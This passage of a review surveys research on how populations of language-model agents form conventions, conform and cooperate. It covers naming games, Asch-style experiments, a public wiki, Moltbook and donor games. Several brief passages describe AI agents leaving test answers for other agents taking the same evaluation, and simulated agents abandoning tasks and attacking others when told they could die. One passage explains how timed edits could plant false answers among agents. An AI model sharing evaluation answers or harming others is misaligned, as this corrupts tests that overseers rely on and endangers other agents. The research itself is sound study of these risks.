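All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama, all from 2023 or 2024. Groups came to agree on a single letter with all four models. They took about 15 rounds with three of the models and longer with the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement.

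If the agents had no preferences, each of the ten letters should have won about one run in ten, but some won far more often than others. Individual preferences can cause this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, individual agents strongly preferred A from the start, and groups always settled on it. But Claude and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters in their first choices, and their groups still favoured particular ones. This is called collective bias, a group's tendency to settle on one option more than its members' separate preferences would predict.

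### How neutral agents become a biased group

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the process in Llama 3.1 agents that chose between only two letters, Q and M. In the first round, agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, not significantly different from half. In the second, they almost always kept their letter if it had matched their partner's, and otherwise switched to the letter their partner had chosen. Their partners had been about equally likely to choose either letter, so agents still chose M about half the time (48.7 per cent).

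After two rounds, an agent very probably has one of eight histories, which are about equally likely. The table groups them in pairs that are identical except that M and Q are swapped. For each round, the agent's letter comes first and its partner's second.

| History | Chooses M next | Same history with letters exchanged | Chooses Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| M–Q, then Q–M | 84.8% | Q–M, then M–Q | 45.1% |
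| Q–Q, then Q–M | 93.6% | M–M, then M–Q | 84.1% |
| Q–M, then M–M | 100% | M–Q, then Q–Q | 99.6% |
| M–M, then M–M | 99.9% | Q–Q, then Q–Q | 98.9% |

The percentage for M is higher in every row, whereas the two would be equal if the agent had no preference. Over all eight histories, agents choose M 56.3 per cent of the time. Most of the difference comes from the first row, where the agent has failed to match twice. In that case, it usually adopts its latest partner's letter if that letter is M, but does so less than half the time if it is Q.

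In the next round, agents are therefore more likely to meet M than Q. They match on M more often, and because they repeat what has matched, M becomes more common still. Testing agents one at a time with empty memories would not reveal this bias, because it appears only once they have a history. The bias also does not depend on the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Flint Ashery and colleagues found a strong bias by the second round when they tested Llama 3.1 without that training, using two random strings that it chose equally often at first.

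The favoured letter was also harder to replace. After a group had agreed on one letter, the researchers added committed agents, which always used the other. In one case, 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) was enough to change the convention. In another, it took 67 per cent. Centola and colleagues' human groups changed at about 25 per cent, and agents that followed the majority of their last five encounters would change at about 17 per cent. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

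### When the outcome stops depending on luck

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words from a test for stereotypes, such as "her" and "his". They used four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. In groups of 24, interaction could do three things to the preferences that agents had at the start:

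- It could amplify a preference, as with "American" and "Mexican" in Llama groups.
- It could create one where agents had none, as with "White" and "African".
- It could reverse one. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Groups of models with similar starting preferences could also end up favouring different words, "her" for Phi-4 and QwQ and "his" for GPT-4o and Llama. City St George's, the London university where Flint works, notes that this bias is a mismatch between what agents prefer and what their group settles on, not a departure from human values.

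To study much larger groups, Flint and colleagues simulated the agents instead of running the models during the game. With two words and a memory of up to five rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. The researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word after every history, and the simulated agents chose words at random according to those probabilities. For three combinations of model and word pair, the results of 1,000 simulated runs at each group size closely matched those of 20 or 50 runs with the live model. The findings about thousands of agents come only from simulation, but the extrapolation is fairly safe because a live agent also bases its choice only on its recent history.

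As the simulated groups grew, their choices became more predictable. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63 per cent of runs at the smallest size shown, and in 72, 98 and 100 per cent as size increased. Above a threshold size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold was as low as two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

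Small groups vary because chance in the early choices can outweigh a slight preference. Suppose each agent independently chooses M with a probability of 56.3 per cent. Q will be the more popular letter about one time in five in a group of 24, but less than once in 10,000 times in a group of 1,000.

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues left luck out altogether. Write x_k for the share of agents with history k, and P_k(i, j) for the probability that an agent with history i has history k after meeting an agent with history j. Then

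dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term removes agents whose history changes when they play again, and the sum adds those who arrive at history k. For some word pairs, agreement on the less favoured word is unstable, so a few departures from it spread until the group has switched. For others, agreement on either word is stable, but a group that starts with empty memories always ends up with the favoured one. Large Llama groups never agreed on a word when the pair was "old" and "young" or "less" and "more".

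### Who meets whom

In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) put simulated agents with the same stored probabilities into networks of 1,000 to 100,000. When each agent had only four neighbours, QwQ groups took between 1.3 and 12 times as long to agree as when all agents could meet. Llama groups showed no consistent pattern.

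Changing the network changed which word won in only two of 42 combinations of model and word pair, both with GPT-4o. When everyone could meet, "tall" beat "short" in at least 99.5 per cent of runs, but when each agent had four neighbours, "short" won in at least 94.5 per cent. Llama groups failed to agree on "old" or "young" when everyone could meet, but succeeded in the sparse network. They failed again when the program gave agents new neighbours before every meeting, so they needed repeated contact with the same few partners.

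The size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention depended on its members' positions in the network. Where a few agents had many connections, a median of 3 per cent was enough if they held the best-connected positions. It took 16 per cent in random positions and 35 per cent in the least connected ones.

Experiments with live models have used much smaller networks. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, linked each of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents to three others and ran the game 432 times. In networks without tight clusters, agents that remembered two rounds matched 99.6 per cent of the time by the end, while those that remembered ten matched 85 per cent of the time, apparently because they held on to outdated information. In clustered networks, agents matched about nine times in ten regardless of how many rounds they remembered,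 but more competing letters stayed in use, so a group can match often while still being divided over which letter to use.

Groups can also divide if agents mostly meet others like themselves. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, ran groups of ten agents on a mixture of small models and had them choose between invented labels. When a program paired only agents with similar preferences, 21 of 126 runs with memory ended in agreement, compared with 78 when agents had the same number of meetings with random partners. Some mixed groups stayed divided even though their models often met and each model could reach agreement in a group of its own. Results from groups of identical agents may therefore overstate how easily agents from different companies would agree.

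More randomness in a model's answers can also slow or speed up agreement, depending on the model. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), live models decided whether to accept a partner's word. More randomness slowed agreement in groups of a small Llama model because agents too often dropped their own words for an unfamiliar one. It sped up agreement in groups of Phi-3, whose agents otherwise collected more than 30 words each and were slow to discard them.

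### Have the models read about this game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised two objections to the original experiment. One was that the program itself cut an agent's options down to the last word that had matched, which would make agreement trivial. Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that this rule is part of the standard game and doesn't explain how pairs with different words come to agree. Later experiments answer this objection better. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert offered their agents all ten letters every time, with only a plain record of recent rounds, and the number of letters in use still fell quickly. Saab and Abdallah also offered every label each time, and most of their single-model groups with memory ended in complete agreement.

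The more serious objection is that published research on coordination games is probably in the models' training text, so the agents may be reproducing its results. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether they recalled any known theory. Most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match was to repeat it, and many predicted that the players would converge. Replacing the letters with strange symbols would not hide the structure of the game. Barrie and Törnberg add that research can influence people in the same way, since economics students are more likely to reach equilibrium in such games.

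In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues reported that every model they asked answered as if it were playing against one partner, not a whole population. The models advised repeating the first successful choice, which would leave a large group divided. An agent following that advice would also ignore a committed minority and have no reason to abandon an established letter, yet Llama 3.1 agents did abandon one. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that it is difficult to test conclusively whether a prompt overrides a model's existing knowledge.

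The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The agents may well have learned from their training text to copy a partner after a mismatch, but they probably did not learn from it that Llama 3.1 favours M over Q after two failures, or that its groups reverse a preference once they have six members. Flint and colleagues' simulated agents reproduce these group results by looking up one probability at a time, so they need no information about where the group is heading. There is therefore good evidence that the group outcome emerges from interaction, but where each agent's way of choosing comes from is still an open question.

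Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that the choices fitted a simple rule of picking the letter that recent partners had used most. This resembles the best response in Young's model, but a language model could have learned it from game theory or from ordinary descriptions of people fitting in. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no one has published, or examining a language model's internal activity for signs of recognition. The most decisive test would be to train two language models that differ only in whether their training text includes research on coordination, and then have groups of each play the game. If both formed conventions in the same way, recall of that research could not explain the result.

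### Three tests for a norm

Agreement alone does not make a norm, whatever its origin. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests that look only at behaviour:

1. Do the members of the group become more alike in some respect?
2. If they lose the means to affect what others have at stake, does the pattern disappear?
3. If the group starts again under similar conditions, does it sometimes settle on a different pattern?

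A pattern that survives the intervention in the second test may come from something in the environment, such as the animals' shared water source. The pattern still counts as socially maintained if members of the same community once upheld it, as when people keep following a custom that is no longer enforced. The third test excludes cases such as the race between trading firms, because that race always leads to the same result.

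Anagnou and Salge conclude that the naming game with 24 agents passes the test. The agents converge on a letter, either agent in a pair can make the other lose 50 points by choosing a different letter, and different runs end with different letters. They call the third result weak because collective bias favours some letters. The second result depends on the rules of the game. A direct test would be to remove the points and check whether agreement collapses.

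The same game fails the third test in groups larger than Flint and colleagues' threshold. Small GPT-4o groups can settle on either "White" or "African", so the winning word is a norm by this definition. Larger groups always settle on "African", so it isn't a norm there, even though the model, the words and the points are the same. "Short" beats "tall" in a sparse network, but that doesn't change the result, because the test compares groups under similar conditions. The test is a little odd, since a group passes if one word wins 98 per cent of the time and fails if it wins every time. Reporting how often each outcome occurs would be more informative than a pass or fail.

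Lewis's definition gives a different answer because it requires only an alternative that people would have been content to follow, whereas Anagnou and Salge count only alternatives that groups actually reach. For some word pairs, large groups usually settle on one word but would keep using the other if they started out agreeing on it, so the usual word is still a convention in Lewis's sense.

If norms are defined by approval and disapproval, even the small groups have conventions but no norms. Both agents lose 50 points when their letters don't match, regardless of which one departed from the usual letter, and neither has chosen to punish the other. The game is more like driving on the left than like queueing, and Anagnou and Salge's definition of norms is broad enough to include both.

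### Stakes from the prompt and stakes from training

The agents in the naming game acted as if they cared about matching because the researchers told them to collect points and awarded points for matches. Anagnou and Salge call this a context-level stake. Game theory already predicts that players with such payoffs will form conventions. The experiments therefore show that language models can sustain a convention when someone gives them a reason to, but not which conventions they would form for reasons of their own.

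Anagnou and Salge call a stake that comes from training an emulated stake. In the naming game, the points gave the agents a reason to match, while training gave them a leaning towards M. That leaning is a stake only if others can influence the agent through it.

Outside the laboratory, agents often have no score to maximise. A firm might tell a purchasing agent to "get a good deal", while the agent's training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. If many such agents dealt with one another, nobody could predict from a table of payoffs what customs they would develop. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment in which language models chose between human-written and machine-written versions of product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries. The models preferred the machine-written versions more often than human judges did, although they had no points to gain. If such models made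 purchasing decisions, sellers would have a reason to let models write their advertisements, which could keep the practice going.

Anagnou and Salge also discuss a simulation in which agents read that they would die if they ran out of energy. Many then abandoned tasks that required crossing a lethal area, and some attacked others when food was very scarce. Anagnou and Salge consider this weaker evidence. They suggest that the agents inherited negative associations with death from human writing rather than a biological drive to survive.

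They propose looking for inherited stakes by comparing agents given explicit payoffs with agents given only an open question, such as what they would recommend. Testing a model before and after its further training could show which stage produced the stake. Researchers would then let the agents reward and punish one another, and would apply the three tests. They would need to record what agents do as well as what they say, since an agent may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again.

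## How do language models copy one another?

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three others matched it in length. The answer was obvious, but several people secretly working for Asch answered first, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), participants went along with the wrong answer about 32 per cent of the time. This fell to 5.5 per cent when one other person gave the right answer.

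In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. In informational influence, people conform because others may be right, as when a visitor follows the crowd to find the station exit. In normative influence, they conform because they want others to accept them, as when a guest who dislikes a pudding praises it because everyone else has. Normative influence matters more for norms, because a group can enforce a norm only on someone who cares how the group reacts.

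### A majority made of text

Researchers repeat Asch's experiment with a language model by writing the other participants' answers into its context. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four small models on questions that each could answer correctly alone. Before each question, the models saw up to nine participants choose the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer more often as more participants gave it. When the participants gave a variety of wrong answers instead, Llama 3 stayed about as accurate as before.

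Models conformed more often when they had been less confident in their own answer, which suggests informational influence. Further training to follow instructions made all four models conform less, though only slightly in the two that had conformed little before. Anagnou and Salge infer that the tendency comes from human writing, as an inherited stake. They don't count it as a norm, because the other participants are lines of text that cannot react to the model.

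Another, simpler explanation is that models continue repeated text. After five lines that read "I choose B", the most likely next line is "I choose B", whoever is speaking. Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed less when an organiser reported once that everyone had chosen B than when the prompt repeated the answer. The majority was just as large, so at least part of the effect came from repetition.

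A single dissenter made Asch's participants conform less, but it doesn't have that effect on every model. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Qwen2 72B conformed 30.0 per cent of the time when all six others agreed and 39.9 per cent when one of them gave the right answer. A smaller majority did reduce conformity in Llama 3 70B, from 69.9 per cent when six others agreed to 32.6 per cent when only three did.

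Soffer and colleagues found that the effect of a dissenter depends on group labels. They told 12 models that they and their peers belonged to groups, some of them as arbitrary as Blue and Green, and then showed them peers who agreed on a wrong answer. Without labels, the models adopted it 13.3 per cent of the time. With labels, the averages were:

| Who gives the wrong answer | Nobody dissents | Correct dissenter from the model's group | Correct dissenter from the other group |
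|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

A correct answer from the other group made models more likely to repeat their own group's mistake. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, conformity without labels fell to 6.7 per cent and most of the group effects disappeared.

### Bananas, apples and performance reviews

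In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of influence with a question that had no right answer. They told each model that it was in a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple, that it privately preferred one fruit, and that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. They then changed the prompt one sentence at a time and measured how often the model voted with its colleagues.

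Four of the six models conformed more often when the ballot was named instead of secret. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot, but conformed much more often when the vote would count in its performance review. Most models also conformed more if they would keep working with the same colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the Llama models tested, responded to none of these changes. Five models conformed more when they read that their colleagues had seen the room and noted its colours and lighting, an example of informational influence.

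A language model has no job to lose, so it may just have been continuing a story in which employees agree with one another before a review. But its vote still depended on how others would react, and a group could use that to enforce a norm. The experiment doesn't show how strong this influence is, because the model's preference for a fruit came from a single sentence in the prompt and was easy to give up.

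Influence can also spread through irrelevant details. In another version, six models read about past meetings in which a large majority had sided with a colleague in a green shirt. Three of them then agreed more often with a different colleague when that colleague wore green rather than yellow, and one did the opposite.

### How far will newer models go?

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled in the blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed the words it favoured. It then chose among four words, both alone and after reading that other participants had all picked a word it chose less often.

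When the other participants gave a word that the model already used at least 5 per cent of the time, one participant raised that word's share of the model's answers by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, a word that the model had never used gained 30 points if it was close in meaning to the model's most common word, and nothing if it was far from it. Five participants had nearly the same effect as ten.

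Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call conformity towards favoured words informational and conformity towards unused words closer to normative, but they use these terms only as labels. A model may still judge a near-synonym it didn't happen to write to be a good answer. Their results are therefore little evidence that these models will give answers they judge plainly wrong in order to match a group. The results do suggest that a group could move a model's answers a long way through a series of small, plausible steps.

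### Following the majority in large groups

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied what happens when every member of a group can conform. They gave each agent one of two opinions at random, with no reason to prefer either. A program then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked it to choose again. If m is the share of the group with the first opinion minus the share with the second, most models chose the first with a probability close to

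P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of the group hold the first opinion, so m is 0.2. With β = 1, an agent chooses that opinion about 60 per cent of the time, much as if it copied a random member. With β = 2, it chooses that opinion 69 per cent of the time, which is conformist transmission.

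A group needs β above 1 to form a lasting majority, and a higher β to become unanimous. With β = 1.5, a large group settles at about 93 per cent on one side, with a few agents always switching back. Full agreement comes quickly only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models β also fell as groups grew. Llama 3 70B could reliably agree in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o in groups of about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo in groups of about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. These models are now old. Among them, the more capable ones generally followed the majority more closely.

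The same tendency can carry a group to an opinion that its members lean against. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a number h for a model's own leaning:

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

When β = 2 and h = 0.2, agents in an evenly divided group choose the favoured opinion 69 per cent of the time, so the group moves towards it. But if fewer than about 28 per cent hold that opinion at the start, the majority's influence outweighs the leaning, and the group moves the other way until about 94 per cent hold the other opinion. With this β, a group can get stuck on the opinion it leans against only if h is below about 0.27. With β = 3, the limit rises to 0.43.

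The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents that started evenly divided always came to favour "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90 per cent of agents started with "biological sex classification", nearly all groups kept it. Adding 35 agents that never changed their minds could also push a group to that opinion, and the group kept it after those agents left. By contrast, groups always returned from "fossil fuels" to "renewable energy". Gemma 3 27B groups could get stuck on the opinion they would not have reached from an even split in more than 60 per cent of the pairs, and GPT-5 mini groups could in about 30 per cent.

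De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call these outcomes misaligned, but they judged this against the group's own leaning, not human values, and one of the choices was between cats and dogs. The agents saw only a list of opinions, without arguments, and the researchers turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum in the models that allowed it. Reasoning halved conformity in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, so groups that reason before answering may be harder to trap.

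### Notes on a public wiki

In all these experiments, researchers decided what the models would see. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents wrote to one another on a small public wiki while OpenAI was testing them. Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions from public statistics and typically worked for an hour or two before its run ended. Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate, but those that had reached later questions left notes on the questions and their answers for others taking the same test. Four independent researchers published the full record in September.

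De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed 1,201 usernames used to write on wiki pages about the test questions. Because the wiki stored the text of each page after every edit and listed the latest edits across the site, the researchers could compare what each agent wrote with what it could have read beforehand.

**Where to write.** About a third of the agents began by opening a new page. The rest added to an existing one, usually a page that appeared in the last 100 edits. The probability of choosing a page was close to its share of those edits, with a fitted slope of 0.87, where 1 would mean exact proportion.

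Recent activity mattered much more than the number of agents that had already written on a page. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, one with ten recent edits was about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as one with a single recent edit. Among pages with similar recent activity, a few past writers instead of one roughly doubled the chance, but 50 didn't raise it further.

Agents chose their own usernames, such as Sector61ScoutJan12. Together the names contained 4,128 pieces, such as "Scout" and "Agent", but only 256 different ones. Each piece appeared in new names about as often as it had in recent ones. The last 30 names predicted a newcomer's choice far better than the 30 before them, and names on the page where the newcomer first wrote predicted it better than names elsewhere. Pieces gained and lost popularity within days.

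The researchers also tracked 17 choices between two ways of writing the same thing. The probability that an agent used a form rose almost in proportion to that form's share of the page. The slope was 0.94 for terms coined on the wiki, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round, 0.86 for habits such as writing "1,234" or "1234", and 0.79 for near-synonyms such as "deadline" and "horizon". When the page and recent edits elsewhere favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72 per cent of the time.

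### How well does copying explain the record?

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia built a simple model of each choice. In the model of pages, each simulated agent has a 26 per cent chance of opening a new page. Otherwise it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on the page where that edit was made. Each edit makes its page more likely to be picked again, so a few pages attract many agents even though none is better than the others. In the model, 8.4 per cent of pages attracted at least ten agents and 0.5 per cent at least 40, compared with 9.7 and 0.7 per cent in the record. The test is fairly demanding because the researchers took the 26 per cent directly from the data instead of adjusting it to fit.

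They model the names as neutral copying, which also describes baby names. Each piece of a new name is copied from one of the last 30 names, except for 7 per cent of pieces, which are invented. The model produced 252 different pieces, close to the 256 in the real names, and used the most popular piece 477 times, compared with 432 in the real names. The researchers chose the 7 per cent to match these two numbers, so the better evidence for the model is that it also reproduced how common the other pieces were.

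The wording model needs two parameters for each choice. If a share ρ of what an agent can see uses form A, the agent writes A with probability

P = a + (1 − a − b)ρ

where a is the chance that it writes A out of habit when it sees only B, and b is the chance of the reverse. The two add up to 0.09 on average for terms coined on the wiki and 0.28 for habits such as number formats. Suppose each group of agents reads only what the previous group wrote. After five groups, 62 per cent of an initial push towards a coined term would remain, but only 19 per cent of a push towards an unusual number format. New terms are therefore easier to plant than new habits.

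Other causes may account for some of the apparent copying. Many agents received the same task at about the same time, which gave them a reason to write on the same page, and their activity put that page among the recent edits. Agents running on similar models may also produce similar names, but shared habits alone can't easily explain why agents settled on different forms on different pages. The record also doesn't show what each agent read, and one agent could use several names.

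The agents on the wiki copied each option roughly in proportion to how common it was, while most models in the experiments on large groups favored the majority more strongly than that. This is possibly because the models in those experiments saw a list of votes and chose between two options, whereas the wiki agents picked up names and wording as they worked. Unlike strong conformity, proportional copying doesn't lock a group into one option.

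### Conventions without enforcement

"R4" and "#4" are conventions, because either would have worked and agents reproduced the form others had used. But De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia's analysis gives no evidence that agents criticised or excluded those that used the other form, so it doesn't show that these conventions were norms.

The wiki would pass one of Anagnou and Salge's tests, since different pages settled on different forms under similar conditions. But they also require that agents can affect each other, and most writers had finished before later readers arrived, so a reader who disliked "#4" could rarely do anything to the agent that wrote it. The wiki's moderator deleted almost all the pages, but typically about 15 days after their creation, far too late for their writers to learn from it.

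Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying the logs of such systems with changes. Researchers could replace "R4" with "#4" on a page to confirm that agents copy it, and then add a complaint about "#4". If agents who read the complaint avoided "#4" and complained about it themselves, that would be evidence of a norm.

### What is recent and what works

Copying recent activity can be useful because a page that others have just edited is more likely to concern a test still in progress, and a shared vocabulary helps newcomers understand the notes. The winning strategy in Rendell and colleagues' tournament likewise gave older information less weight, but it also compared payoffs, and it benefited because others usually performed the best behaviour they knew. A recent edit shows only that somebody wrote something, so copying it does not filter out mistakes in the same way.

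Timing can therefore matter more than quality. Suppose one agent makes 20 of the last 100 edits on a single page during a quiet night. Under the page model, the first agent to arrive in the morning has about a 15 per cent chance of writing there, whether or not the page contains anything useful. Someone could exploit this to spread a false answer without access to the models. In a human group, older members might remember an earlier convention and object, but hardly any of these agents had been there long enough.

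Such influence can also fade quickly, because names that had dropped out of the last 30 had little effect. Pages preserve wording for longer, but only while agents keep visiting them.

### Do agents on Moltbook change one another?

Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote in themed communities, as on Reddit. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the statistical patterns seen on human networks, though it notes doubts about whether all the users are AI agents. These patterns are weak evidence of human-like social life, because copying recent edits was enough to make a few pages on the wiki very popular.

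In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for lasting influence and found almost none. They checked whether an agent's next ten posts resembled the more popular of its previous ten. The resemblance was no greater than when they shuffled the votes at random. Agents also didn't write more like a post after commenting on it, and the most influential agents changed from day to day.

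*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion using data from the network's first month. Agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most successful post, and their posts moved further from the interests in their profiles. These findings are compatible with Li, Li and Zhou's, because an agent can post more and move off topic without moving towards what others liked. Also, an agent whose most successful post happened to come early would have more posts after it than before it, even if the agent ignored votes.

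Feng and colleagues also found agents complaining about a token-trading scheme, which is closer to a norm. The scheme's posts made up 96 per cent of all posts on 9 February. Of 886 posts discussing the scheme in unrelated communities, 305 complained, some in communities that the scheme had never reached. One agent objected that there were "zero actual conversations". These complaints express disapproval, but they don't show that anyone stopped posting because of them.

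Communities can develop their own style even if none of their members change. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 communities over about 18 weeks, during which the differences between their vocabularies grew by about a third. Newcomers already wrote in a way that suited the community they joined, and those that fitted in best stayed active longer. Long-standing members did not become more alike. If 60 per cent of newcomers write in the local style and stay twice as long as the others, about 75 per cent of members at any time will write that way, although none has learnt it there. Some of the largest communities became more varied rather than more uniform.

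The studies of the wiki and Moltbook measured different things, which may be why the wiki's agents seem far more impressionable. On the wiki, researchers compared an agent's writing with the page it was editing. On Moltbook, Li, Li and Zhou looked at posts an agent wrote later, when the text it had commented on might no longer be in its context. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) likewise suggests that agents on Moltbook respond mainly to the immediate conversation and not to the mood of previous days. Language models can evidently copy text in their context without retaining it. How much they retain probably depends on their memory, and researchers disagree about how much memory Moltbook's agents have. Li, Li and Zhou list them as having memory of their own, while Li, Han and colleagues found no sign that they store and retrieve past experiences.

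## Do language model populations evolve cooperation over generations?

A population can change over time even if its agents remember nothing from one day to the next, as long as unsuccessful agents disappear and newcomers learn from successful ones. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether a population of language models would become more generous in this way.

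### A gift that doubles

Twelve agents, all running on the same model, start with 10 units each of some resource and play 12 rounds. In each round, a program pairs them at random. One agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give up, and the other receives twice that amount. Donors and recipients swap roles in the next round. Suppose a donor with 74 units gives half of them to a recipient with 56. The donor now has 37 and the recipient has 130, so the pair's total has risen from 130 to 167, but the donor has 37 fewer units than if it had given nothing.

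No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never give anything back to its donor. Giving can benefit the donor only through indirect reciprocity, in which others give more to agents that have been generous. Each donor therefore reads what share the recipient gave in the previous round, what share the agent that received that gift had given in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

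Each agent writes its strategy in one sentence before play begins. After play, the six agents with the most units survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own. This continues for ten generations. Agents know that the half with the most units will survive, but not how many rounds they will play. Because agents compete only within their own population, this selection rule does not directly favour generosity. An agent that gives nothing is more likely to survive, unless others notice and give it less.

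Small differences in generosity produce very large differences in wealth. If nobody gives anything, everyone ends with 10 units. The average is about 394 if everyone always gives half, and about 931 if everyone gives 60 per cent. The maximum, when everyone gives everything, is 30,720.

### Rises, declines and crashes

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models from 2024, which are now old. In a second version, donors could also spend some units to take twice as many from the recipient.

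| Model | Wealth over ten generations | Encounters with punishment | Effect of allowing punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose in three of five runs | 0.06% | Higher wealth |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rose in several runs, then crashed | 14.29% | Much lower wealth |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly in all five runs | 1.65% | Little change |

In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent of its resources. In the two that failed, it gave away 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation never develops in a population that starts below some minimum level of generosity. Five runs are too few to be sure, since the two failed runs would have the two lowest figures one time in ten even if initial generosity had no bearing on the outcome.

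Strategies also became more elaborate. One first-generation Claude agent opened with a gift of 40 per cent. A tenth-generation agent opened with 62 per cent, assigned different weights to the last three gifts in the chain, and gave less to anyone who had given under 24 per cent. It also planned to give more towards the end of the game, which had no effect because agents never knew when the end was near. In the GPT-4o example, the opening gift fell from 20 to 6 per cent.

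When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, Claude agents cooperated less and the Gemini agents' gains in cooperation disappeared. A small gift may mean that an agent is selfish, or that it refused to reward someone selfish. Donors can tell the difference only if they also know how that agent's partner had behaved.

Punishment itself probably did not make the Claude populations richer. Agents punished each other in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, or about four times in the roughly 7,200 encounters across five runs. The prompt's warning that others might punish them may have made agents more generous. Chance could also explain the difference, given how much the runs varied.

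### Newer models in other games

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested four newer models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies and turned them into short programs. The programs then competed in simulated populations of 12, in which successful types replaced others until only one was left. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Neutral strategies, which also mostly cooperated, won most often in the other two.

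GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four, whereas GPT-4o had come last in the donor game. The difference between the games probably explains much of this reversal. In an earlier experiment with the same prisoner's dilemma and the standard prompt, cooperation won 53 per cent of runs with both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini. Cooperation also won less often when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and one move in ten went wrong. Aggression then won 52 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 67 per cent expected if all three types had been equally successful.

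Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, each with an agent that ran on one of three recent models and was instructed to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users tended to copy the model and instruction of higher earners. In a common-fund game played in groups of four, 40 per cent of users still had public-spirited agents after 2,000 generations. In groups of 64, only 11 per cent did, and the population's total earnings were close to the lowest possible.

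Group size matters partly because each contribution was doubled and shared equally among the group. Someone who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 units in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of public-spirited agents. If half the users have such agents, a public-spirited agent in a group of four has a one in eight chance that the other three members are all public-spirited too. In a group of 64, this almost never happens.

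Both experiments show which strategies survive once a model has written them, but not whether newer models would learn generosity by reading survivors' advice, as Vallinder and Hughes's agents could.

### Punishing the punishers

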